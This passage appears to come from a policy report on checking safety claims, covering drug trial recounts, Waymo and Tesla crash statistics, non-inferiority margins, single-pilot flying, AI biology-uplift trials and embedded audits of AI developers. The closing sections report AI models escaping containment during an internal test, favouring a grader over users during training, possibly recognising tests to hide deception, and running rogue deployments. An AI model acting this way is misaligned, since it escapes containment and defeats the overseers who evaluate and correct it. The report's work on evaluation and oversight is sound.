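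RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. This can bias the results even if the committee that decides what counts as a heart attack doesn't know. The committee sees only the cases and documents that others send it, and someone who knows the treatment can send less, deliberately or not.

In 2010, Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, went through the trial's records and found a dozen patients on rosiglitazone who seemed to have had serious heart problems that the trial had not counted. The trial had so few heart attacks that a dozen missed cases could matter. He wrote that he would have rejected the study's design as "inappropriate and biased" if anyone had asked him beforehand, as Medical Xpress (2010) reported. That July, 12 of the FDA's 33 advisers voted to take the drug off the market. The agency kept it on sale but severely restricted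 who could prescribe and receive it.

The FDA also required GSK to commission a new review of every death, heart attack and stroke in RECORD. Lopes (2013) describes the method. A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute searched the original data for possible events, including ones the trial had missed, and judged them without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The team also asked the doctors at the trial's sites for more documents and for information about patients the trial had lost track of.

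*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the search added only 328 person-years of follow-up on deaths, or about 1.3 percent, for a total of 25,833 (one person-year is one patient followed for one year). The new judgements again showed no significant difference between the drugs in deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Preston Dunnmon, another FDA reviewer, called the work "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive" and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*.

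Nissen was unconvinced, telling NEJM (2013) that Duke could judge only the files GSK gave it, and that GSK had a strong incentive to choose them carefully because it was facing lawsuits over the drug. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reported that Marciniak raised the same worry and argued that the FDA, rather than GSK, should have sent Duke the data. Duke partly addressed this objection by making requests to the trial sites, which held records that GSK did not control. But Marciniak's suggestion would have taken very little effort and removed most of the doubt.

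In June 2013 more than half of a 26-member panel favoured easing or ending the restrictions, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. In November the FDA announced that it would remove many of them. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency's concern was "considerably reduced". The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes an FDA statement that RECORD did "not confirm the signal" of 2007.

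That wording was rightly careful. RECORD's original confidence interval for heart attacks extended to a 63 percent increase, well above the 43 percent that Nissen and Wolski had found. The Duke team could show that the original investigators had not miscounted in the drug's favour, at least in the files it had, but it couldn't make up for the small number of heart attacks. A regulator can reasonably lift restrictions on that basis, since the results for death and for heart disease as a whole were reassuring, but it should not claim to have shown that the drug doesn't cause heart attacks.

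Outside teams have since done similar work on other drugs. After feedback from the FDA, Merck hired an academic group to rejudge events in its trial of sitagliptin, another diabetes drug. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022) rejudged a set of events that included all the possible major cardiovascular events the first committee had decided not to count. Checking those events is efficient because a committee that favoured the drug would have biased the result mainly by excluding real events.

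### What outsiders can do with Waymo's data

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death. It makes no separate claim about deaths. Judging those takes far more miles, as the zero-failure calculation showed.

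Anyone can download the miles Waymo has driven in each city and a list of its crashes. The list gives the number of the report that Waymo had to file with NHTSA for each crash, so an outsider can look it up in the government's database. The company also keeps a log of changes to its data and methods. Waymo (2025) records, for instance, that in June 2025 the website began to focus on the most severe kinds of crash. The files still include the minor ones, so a reader who suspects that those looked worse can check.

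The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has used this material for its own analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies running driverless or test vehicles had sent to NHTSA up to the end of 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car hit by the arm of a parking gate. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable driver would have reported it to the police. This step was necessary because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report crashes at all.

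Only 22 percent passed, even though the researchers counted the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of them in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

This is good evidence for Waymo, though it isn't fully independent of the company. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind. More importantly, the mileage came from Waymo. The researchers had no usable mileage for Waymo's rivals. They found 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but without mileage they couldn't tell whether that was many or few.

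### Which human drivers to compare with

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, mainly because of their estimates of how often human drivers crash there. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27, less than a fifth as many.

Part of the gap comes from how the two analyses handle unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human crash rate by nearly half to account for them. The institute didn't adjust the human rate and instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. The choice of area also contributes to the gap. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most, which are often in the dense and dangerous parts of a city, while the institute used the whole urban region, including Oakland, where Waymo wasn't operating.

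Waymo's choice of area seems fairer, because a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But that choice also favors Waymo, so it helps to check the result without it. Waymo has 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco on its own benchmark. It has about 76 percent fewer when the institute's figures are used for both sides, although that result rests on only five Waymo crashes. Comparing Waymo's own higher figure for its crash rate with the institute's lower figure for human drivers is unfair to the company, but Waymo still has 47 percent fewer. Waymo has fewer injury crashes in all three comparisons, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

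Regulators also have reason to compare Waymo with better-than-average drivers. The human figures include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. In a study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its taxis had 92 percent fewer injury insurance claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so newer cars explained very little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for asking whether the taxis reduce crashes today, but a low one for deciding how safe a driverless car ought to be.

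### Tesla's ten-times claim

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. In July 2025 the company's finance chief said that a car using it was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an air bag went off, but had compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many cars are towed after crashes too mild to set off an air bag.

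The federal data also included air bag crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used those instead, Teslas on driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, rather than ten times. That lowers the estimated reduction in crashes per mile from 90 percent to about 67 percent.

Even that is probably too generous. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so many of the cars in the comparison lack automatic emergency braking. People use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and tend to switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses thirty. Tesla therefore leaves out a crash that happens ten seconds after a driver takes over in alarm.

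In November 2025 Tesla stopped mixing in miles from Autopilot, its simpler highway system, and now claims that FSD is seven times safer. According to Reuters, Tesla still uses the mismatched crash figures. It didn't answer the agency's detailed questions.

Benedetti could correct the human side of the comparison using published government records, but he couldn't correct Tesla's side because Tesla keeps its crash data secret and publishes only the headline rates. FSD may well make driving safer, but outsiders can't tell from what the company has released.

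In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to NHTSA about these flaws. They added that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's own data connection, so a crash violent enough to destroy the equipment may never be counted (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also urged it to make companies report their mileage and the methods behind any safety statistic they advertise. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves nobody in the federal government checking the comparisons that companies make anyway.

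The senators also wrote that only Tesla routinely withholds crash details as confidential business information. That may understate how much other companies withhold. Teoh and colleagues studied driverless vehicles from Waymo, Cruise and other firms, and found that nearly all the crash descriptions they read had redactions and a few were completely blank.

### Signs of trouble

A regulator can look for these problems in a developer's statistic before it has any of the underlying data:

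- Missing denominators. A rate needs a count of events and a measure of exposure for each side of the comparison, and the regulator should ask how many records had blanks. It can then assign all the doubtful exposure to one side and afterwards to the other, as with the 8,881 Teslas. If the answer changes from a fall to a rise, the data haven't settled the question. The 19 incidents that OpenAI has published have no denominator either, since outsiders don't know how many tasks its agents carried out.
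- Changed definitions. The two sides may define an event differently, or the firm may have altered its definition since the last report. National crash figures are an easy trap. America had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one, and a company that counts its own vehicles has to use the second figure. A firm that changes a definition should publish the old and new results side by side for at least one period.
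- A convenient comparison group. The regulator should ask whether a closer match was available and why the firm didn't use it. It can also rerun the result with a benchmark that the firm would dislike. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco shrank under that treatment but did not disappear.
- Data withheld as trade secrets. Some data really would help a competitor, so the regulator should ask what a rival could learn from the particular columns it wants. If the answer is convincing, an outside analyst can work under a confidentiality agreement. But Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes while competing in the same business, which makes it hard for another carmaker to argue that those two things must stay secret.

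## Commission a test that either side could lose

The recount of GSK's rosiglitazone trial could not rule out a 63 percent rise in heart attacks, because the trial had recorded so few of them. When existing data can't settle a dispute, a regulator can order a new study and agree with the developer beforehand on how each side will respond to the result. The study must be one the developer could fail, and it must also be able to show that the regulator's restriction was unnecessary. Many safety studies don't meet this standard. For example, a trial of forty patients will almost never detect a rare side effect, so its sponsor risks little by running it.

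### What to settle before the first participant enrols

Regulators usually make the developer pay, since it would profit from a good result. Who pays matters less than who controls the parts of the study that an interested party could bias. A company can recruit the patients and give out the pills if the regulator has approved the protocol and outsiders judge the outcomes. The regulator can also hire a research institute to keep the company at a distance, but the institute may lack technical details that only the company has.

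The outcome should be the harm that worries the regulator, but it must also happen often enough to measure. Few asthma patients die of an attack in any six months, so a trial that counted only deaths would need an enormous number of people. To avoid this, researchers often combine deaths with more common events, such as hospital admissions, but the combined figure then mostly reflects the admissions.

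No trial can show that a product adds no risk, because every estimate is uncertain. The two sides therefore have to choose the largest added risk they would tolerate, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 2.0, the product passes if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' risks lies below 2.0. The regulator is requiring the study to rule out a doubling of the risk, not predicting one. Like the approval threshold in the weedkiller example, the margin is partly a judgement about values. Regulators can justify a looser margin for a drug that saves many lives than for a food colouring.

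The margin largely determines the size of the study. For two equal groups, a common approximation is

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln *M*)²

where *M* is the margin and the 42 gives a product that adds no risk a 90 percent chance of passing. Ruling out a doubling takes about 87 events, while ruling out a 20 percent increase takes about 1,260. If one patient in 150 has an event, the first trial needs about 13,000 patients and the second about 190,000. Regulators accept margins that sound alarming because tighter ones cost so much more.

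A margin also puts the developer at a disadvantage when a study is too small. In an ordinary trial, which looks for a significant difference, a small study will probably find none, and the developer can announce that it saw no significant increase in harm. If the developer must rule out a margin, the same study will probably fail because the confidence interval will be too wide. But even with a margin, if patients skip their pills or doctors miss side effects, the two groups look more alike, which helps a harmful product pass.

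Staff running the test should actively look for harm. The people who decide what counts as an event shouldn't know who received the product, just as a study's methods should be judged before its results are seen. The two sides should also write down what will happen if the product passes, if it fails, and if the result falls in between, as many do.

### Varenicline and 8,144 smokers

Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale, the FDA received reports of users who had become suicidal or aggressive. Such reports are hard to interpret because quitting smoking can itself upset people, and nobody knows how many of these users would have had the same trouble without the drug. In 2009 the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the labels of varenicline and bupropion, a rival that GSK sold as Zyban. It also ordered the two companies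 to run a large trial (FDA, 2016).

Pfizer had other evidence before that trial finished. In October 2014 the FDA's advisers met to consider observational studies and a pooled analysis of earlier trials, according to SAC Tracker's *Briefing Summary* (2014). The studies were reassuring, but the FDA kept the warning and had good reasons to wait. Doctors who had read the warning might have steered their most troubled patients towards other treatments, which would have made varenicline look safer than it was. Most of the earlier trials hadn't systematically asked patients about psychiatric symptoms, and the last participants in the large trial were due to finish within months.

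*Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports on that trial, known as EAGLES. Pfizer and GSK paid for it, and six of the paper's ten authors worked for one of them or for a contractor. But the FDA had requested the trial and helped design it, and an independent committee reviewed the safety data as they came in.

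The trial enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries. About half had a psychiatric disorder, usually a mood disorder such as depression, that was stable when they joined. Each smoker received varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. Everyone took two sets of pills and wore a patch, and at most one of the three was real, so neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was getting which treatment. At every visit, trained interviewers asked 25 questions about symptoms instead of waiting for people to complain.

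The main outcome covered 16 kinds of symptom. Agitation, aggression, suicidal thoughts and nine others counted if they were moderate or severe. Anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal" counted only if they were severe, because the designers expected them to be more common.

| Smokers with a psychiatric event | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
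| No psychiatric history, published paper | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| No psychiatric history, FDA's figures | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric history, published paper | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Psychiatric history, FDA's figures | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Smokers with no psychiatric history had fewer events on varenicline than on placebo, a result that would have met any reasonable margin. Among smokers with a psychiatric history, the event rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline, with a confidence interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. Severe events in this group were almost equally common on varenicline (1.4 percent) and placebo (1.3 percent).

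The FDA's figures are higher throughout. Its announcement describes the events as "clinically significant" and doesn't explain why its count differs from the paper's, but a broader definition would produce higher figures. On the FDA's figures, the event rate among smokers with a psychiatric history was 2.7 percentage points higher on varenicline than on the placebo, with a rough confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. That increase is on the edge of significance, whereas the paper shows no significant increase. Whether feeling low for a fortnight counted as an event depended on how staff at one of 140 clinics rated it, and blinding can't make all of those ratings consistent.

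In September 2016 Pfizer and the FDA gave the agency's advisers different interpretations of the data, MDedge reported. Ten of the 19 advisers voted to remove Chantix's boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it. Citeline's *Chantix's Boxed Warning* noted that the panel had expressed enough reservations about the trial for the FDA to justify keeping the warning.

A margin might have reduced that disagreement. The companies had chosen the number of smokers to measure the difference with a certain precision, rather than to rule out a stated increase. An adviser who would tolerate four extra events per hundred smokers with a psychiatric history could say that varenicline had passed, at least on the paper's figures, while one who would tolerate only three could say it hadn't.

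The drug's benefits make the looser margin easier to defend. Among smokers with a psychiatric history, 18 percent of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 13 percent on the patch and 8 percent on placebo. For every thousand such smokers who took varenicline instead of placebo, about 100 more quit for that period, and 16 more had a psychiatric event by the paper's count, or 27 by the FDA's. Most of these events were temporary, and smoking kills a large share of people who don't stop.

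The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 and moved the trial's results into an ordinary section of the label. It said that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially for people with a history of mental illness. That is a fair reading of the results, but the process took more than seven years. Anthenelli and colleagues point out that doctors' reluctance to prescribe the most effective drugs left smokers at risk in the meantime.

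### Four inhaler trials with one set of judges

The FDA set a margin in advance when it ordered trials of asthma inhalers. Long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways, and inhaled steroids treat airway inflammation. Many inhalers contain both, and for over a decade these combination inhalers carried a boxed warning about asthma-related death.

The FDA had good reason to expect harm. *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)*, a presentation by Lim of the agency's medical staff, cites two studies of the LABA salmeterol, published in 1993 and 2006, that raised concern about serious asthma attacks. The second suggested that African American patients might face a higher risk. A 2008 FDA analysis found the largest excess risk in children. A plausible explanation is that a LABA taken alone lets people breathe more easily while the inflammation continues.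 If so, adding a steroid might remove the danger, but nobody had shown that it did.

In 2011 the agency required each company with a LABA approved for asthma to compare the LABA plus a steroid with the steroid alone over 26 weeks. Novartis withdrew its product from the American market and stopped its trial early. GSK, Merck and AstraZeneca completed four trials with a total of 41,297 patients, summarised in FDA (2017).

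The companies ran separate trials with a similar design. One joint committee oversaw all the trials and another monitored the data. A third, which did not know what the patients had taken, decided which hospital admissions, intubations (insertions of a breathing tube) and deaths were due to asthma. No company could adopt a definition that suited its own inhaler, and the FDA could combine the results. Each trial had to rule out a doubling of serious events in patients aged 12 and over, or a 2.7-fold increase in younger children.

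| Trial | Serious events, combination | Serious events, steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advair (GSK), 12 and over | 34 | 33 | 1.03 (0.64–1.66) | 2.0 |
| Symbicort (AstraZeneca), 12 and over | 43 | 40 | 1.07 (0.70–1.65) | 2.0 |
| Dulera (Merck), 12 and over | 39 | 32 | 1.22 (0.76–1.94) | 2.0 |
| Advair (GSK), ages 4 to 11 | 27 | 21 | 1.29 (0.73–2.27) | 2.7 |
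| The three trials of patients 12 and over, combined | 116 | 105 | 1.10 (0.85–1.44) | |

All four trials passed, but the companies could have lost. Roughly two more serious attacks among patients on Dulera would have pushed its confidence interval past 2.0, and the children's trial would have failed with the margin used for adults. It is uncomfortable that children got the loosest test, because the FDA had seen the largest excess among them. The margin was presumably looser because their trial had about half as many patients as each of the others. At the top of that trial's confidence interval, the combination would cause nearly nine extra serious attacks per thousand children over six months.

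The trials also provided very little evidence about death, the subject of the boxed warning. Of the 221 older patients with a serious event, two died, both on the combination. If the two treatments were equally safe, both deaths would fall in that group one time in four, so they are not evidence of harm, and they are hardly evidence of safety either. The FDA in effect assumed that a treatment that doesn't put many more people in hospital doesn't kill many more. That assumption is reasonable for asthma, but these trials couldn't confirm it.

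Patients on the combination also had fewer of the milder attacks that need steroid pills or hospital care. Elia, summarising a later combined analysis, reports 9.8 percent, against 11.7 percent on the steroid alone. In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combinations. It kept the warning on LABA-only inhalers because the trials hadn't tested them and the older evidence against them still applied. The agency also acknowledged that the trials "were not designed to show that there is no increase in risk".

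### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. A pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest periods would last two hours or more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying this way could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. EU research funds paid for the study, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it.

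*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the method. The researchers listed what two pilots do together in situations ranging from a routine handover to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with the industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study tiredness, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep, and an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot coped with equipment failures.

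Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up. But few pilots took part, and the fire started after the sleeping pilot had returned to the cockpit. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In another session, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody caught the mistake until the second pilot came back. The researchers also concluded that existing sensors were worse than a colleague at noticing that a pilot had fallen ill. They also had to consider toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take a little over two hours apart on average.

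The manufacturers' case depended on new cockpit systems to support the lone pilot, but they hadn't given the researchers details of these systems. Rutten and colleagues write repeatedly that they therefore couldn't estimate how well the systems would work. The lack of details is only weak evidence against the manufacturers, since systems still in development may not have produced any results to hide.

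EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is different from finding that single-pilot cruising is dangerous. A trial with a margin shows that a product is safe enough if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin, and too dangerous if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval straddles the margin, the trial shows neither. The European study produced no such interval, but its overall result was similarly inconclusive. It did find a shortfall on one narrower point, because today's sensors can't replace a colleague who would notice a sick pilot.

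When a study proves neither side right, the outcome depends on which side had the burden of proof. EASA could reasonably put that burden on the manufacturers, because they wanted to change an arrangement with an excellent safety record. The agency has since refocused its rulemaking on testing advanced cockpit technology on flights with two pilots. It will consider new ways of operating only if the technology proves valuable on those flights.

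This leaves the manufacturers with a long wait, but the study also gave them a definite target. In earlier simulations, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the researchers want any detection system to perform about as well. A manufacturer could pass or fail a test against that target, whereas no simulator experiment could measure a difference in the rate of fatal crashes.

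### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By early 2025, models were answering difficult laboratory questions better than most virologists, which seemed to support the fear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work.

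Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

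The money came from two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big AI developers belong to. The developers would presumably welcome a finding that their models didn't help. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial ended, which would be suspicious if anyone had already seen the results by group, but no one had. The safeguards on publication were weaker, because the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised it. The board could hold back a dangerous result, so it could also have held back an embarrassing one, though nothing suggests that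 it did.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted about 21 people (27 percent) with AI and nine (12 percent) without it, so their forecast for the AI group was about five times too high.

This was a superiority trial, designed to detect a benefit from AI, so its null result is only weak evidence that there is no benefit. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the developers had needed to rule out a doubling, as the inhaler companies did, they would have failed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On a rough calculation, the result was about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, which should change a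 regulator's view only a little. By the formula above, ruling out a doubling when 6 percent succeed would take about 1,450 novices.

In percentage points, the same result looks much more precise. The difference between the groups lies roughly between 10 points in favour of the internet and 7 in favour of AI. In an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial gives a 15-point gain as an example of a future result that would help to guide policy. This trial was large enough to exclude a gain of that size. But for a regulator worried about how many people could make a virus, the ratio seems the better measure, because a rise from 7 people in a hundred to 14 doubles that number. The two sides could have argued for months about which measure to use after the results came in, which is a good reason to choose it in advance, along with the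 margin.

There were also signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result was known, so it deserves less weight. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sensibly treats the trial as some evidence against a large effect, but too little to measure a small one.

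### Why the null result is ageing

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old, and developers have since replaced them several times. The drug tested in EAGLES, by contrast, is chemically the same today as it was in 2011.

The age of the models would matter less if the novices had failed because they were clumsy, since a better chatbot wouldn't fix that. To check, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only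 29 used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 percent. If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

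Experiments done entirely on computers, which require no manual laboratory skill, already show that AI helps novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so people may get more out of them with practice. In early 2026, a regulator could have accepted the laboratory trial as evidence about the models of mid-2025, but that acceptance would have needed an expiry date.

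The METR article proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which a leading developer can easily afford, and the author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. A regulator would also need to decide in advance what result should trigger action. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a starting point. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI. This is opinion rather than measurement, but a regulator that considered a doubling of that risk intolerable would at least know to set its margin well below five.

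### Which AI claims a trial can settle

Trials suit claims about what people can do with a model, if a harmless task can stand in for the dangerous one. Governments can also commission them, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it paid RAND, a research organisation, to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI. Most differences were not significant. AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points, but almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. A test that nearly everyone fails can't show whether AI helps, so a pilot study should first find a level of difficulty that some people can manage.

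Half of the people with AI in that study also had the model refuse a request, so the result mixes what the models could do with how well their safeguards worked. If a developer says its safeguards keep a capable model from helping attackers, a trial could check this directly by giving one group the model with safeguards, another the same model without them, and a third no AI.

A developer may also claim only that its new model is no more dangerous than one already available. A non-inferiority trial suits this claim well, but it has to be big enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small comparison of its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. One person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score, so recruiting one different person could have changed the outcome.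 Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Even a large comparison of this kind can let risk build up from one model to the next, a problem drug researchers call biocreep. If regulators allow each new model to be up to 20 percent more dangerous than the last, five generations could all pass and leave the risk two and a half times as high. They can prevent this by comparing every model with the same baseline, such as a group with no AI.

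Other claims are much harder to test this way. The METR article points out that a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be dangerous, and would need scarce recruits and a way to measure success at something nobody has done before. A trial also can't establish that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a million uses, for the same reason that Google's 1.3 million miles couldn't show that its cars never kill. And good behaviour in a trial can't show that a model won't deceive its developer or evade control, because the model may recognise the experiment, although misbehaviour would disprove the developer's claim.

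Timing can rule out a trial as well. Developers often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, but the biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. A regulator can let the release go ahead and run the trial afterwards if the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer can do neither once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, so in that case the trial has to come before the release.

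## Verify an AI developer's claims from inside the company

Some of AI developers' most important safety claims are about what happens inside the company. A developer may tell a regulator that it watches its own AI agents closely, that its staff handle unreleased models carefully, or that nothing in a model's training rewarded deception. Someone who can only send requests to the finished model can't check any of these claims.

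Developers use their strongest models in their own research, sometimes before releasing them and sometimes without ever releasing them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so testing its public products would not have revealed the weak containment that let them out. Internal safeguards are just as hard to see from outside, because the system that monitors a company's own agents isn't part of the product it sells.

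Claims about training are even harder to verify. A model that learned to be honest can give the same test answers as one that learned what testers like to see. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that found models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Testing only the final version would not have revealed that trend.

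Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. They want developers to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within the company with access close to an employee's. Inspectors already work inside banks, nuclear power stations and meat plants. A meat inspector can test a sausage from a shop for bacteria, but has to enter the plant to see whether the staff clean the machines.

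### How much access each claim needs

Evaluators can verify some claims without being on the premises. The table lists five levels of access, each usually including the ones above it.

| What the evaluator can use | Claims it can check | What still depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the released model behaves; whether it refuses dangerous requests | Everything about training, internal use and unreleased models |
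| Unreleased models, or versions without safeguards | What a model can do before release; how much the safeguards hold back | Whether staff use the same version, and for what |
| Internal documents and data | Whether the public summary matches the company's own records | Whether the records are complete |
| Interviews with staff | How people interpret the records; whether they follow the written procedures | Whether staff speak freely |
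| Code, logs and live systems | Whether monitoring covers what the company says it covers; whether agents can get around it | Anything the company declines to show |

METR's evaluators had a middling level of access for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They examined whether companies' internal agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. They divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Testing a model can show a good deal about means, the harmful things it is able to do. Opportunity depends on whether the company's safeguards would stop the model, so METR also used non-public information from the companies and findings from a recent embedded exercise.

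### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators with the same access can deserve different amounts of trust if one was able to check more of what they saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, but they think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest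 level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A company could probably mislead an AAL-1 auditor if it wanted to, so a clean audit at that level is decent evidence against honest mistakes but much weaker evidence against deliberate concealment. A regulator that suspects concealment should ask for a higher-level audit before giving a clean result much weight.

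Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.
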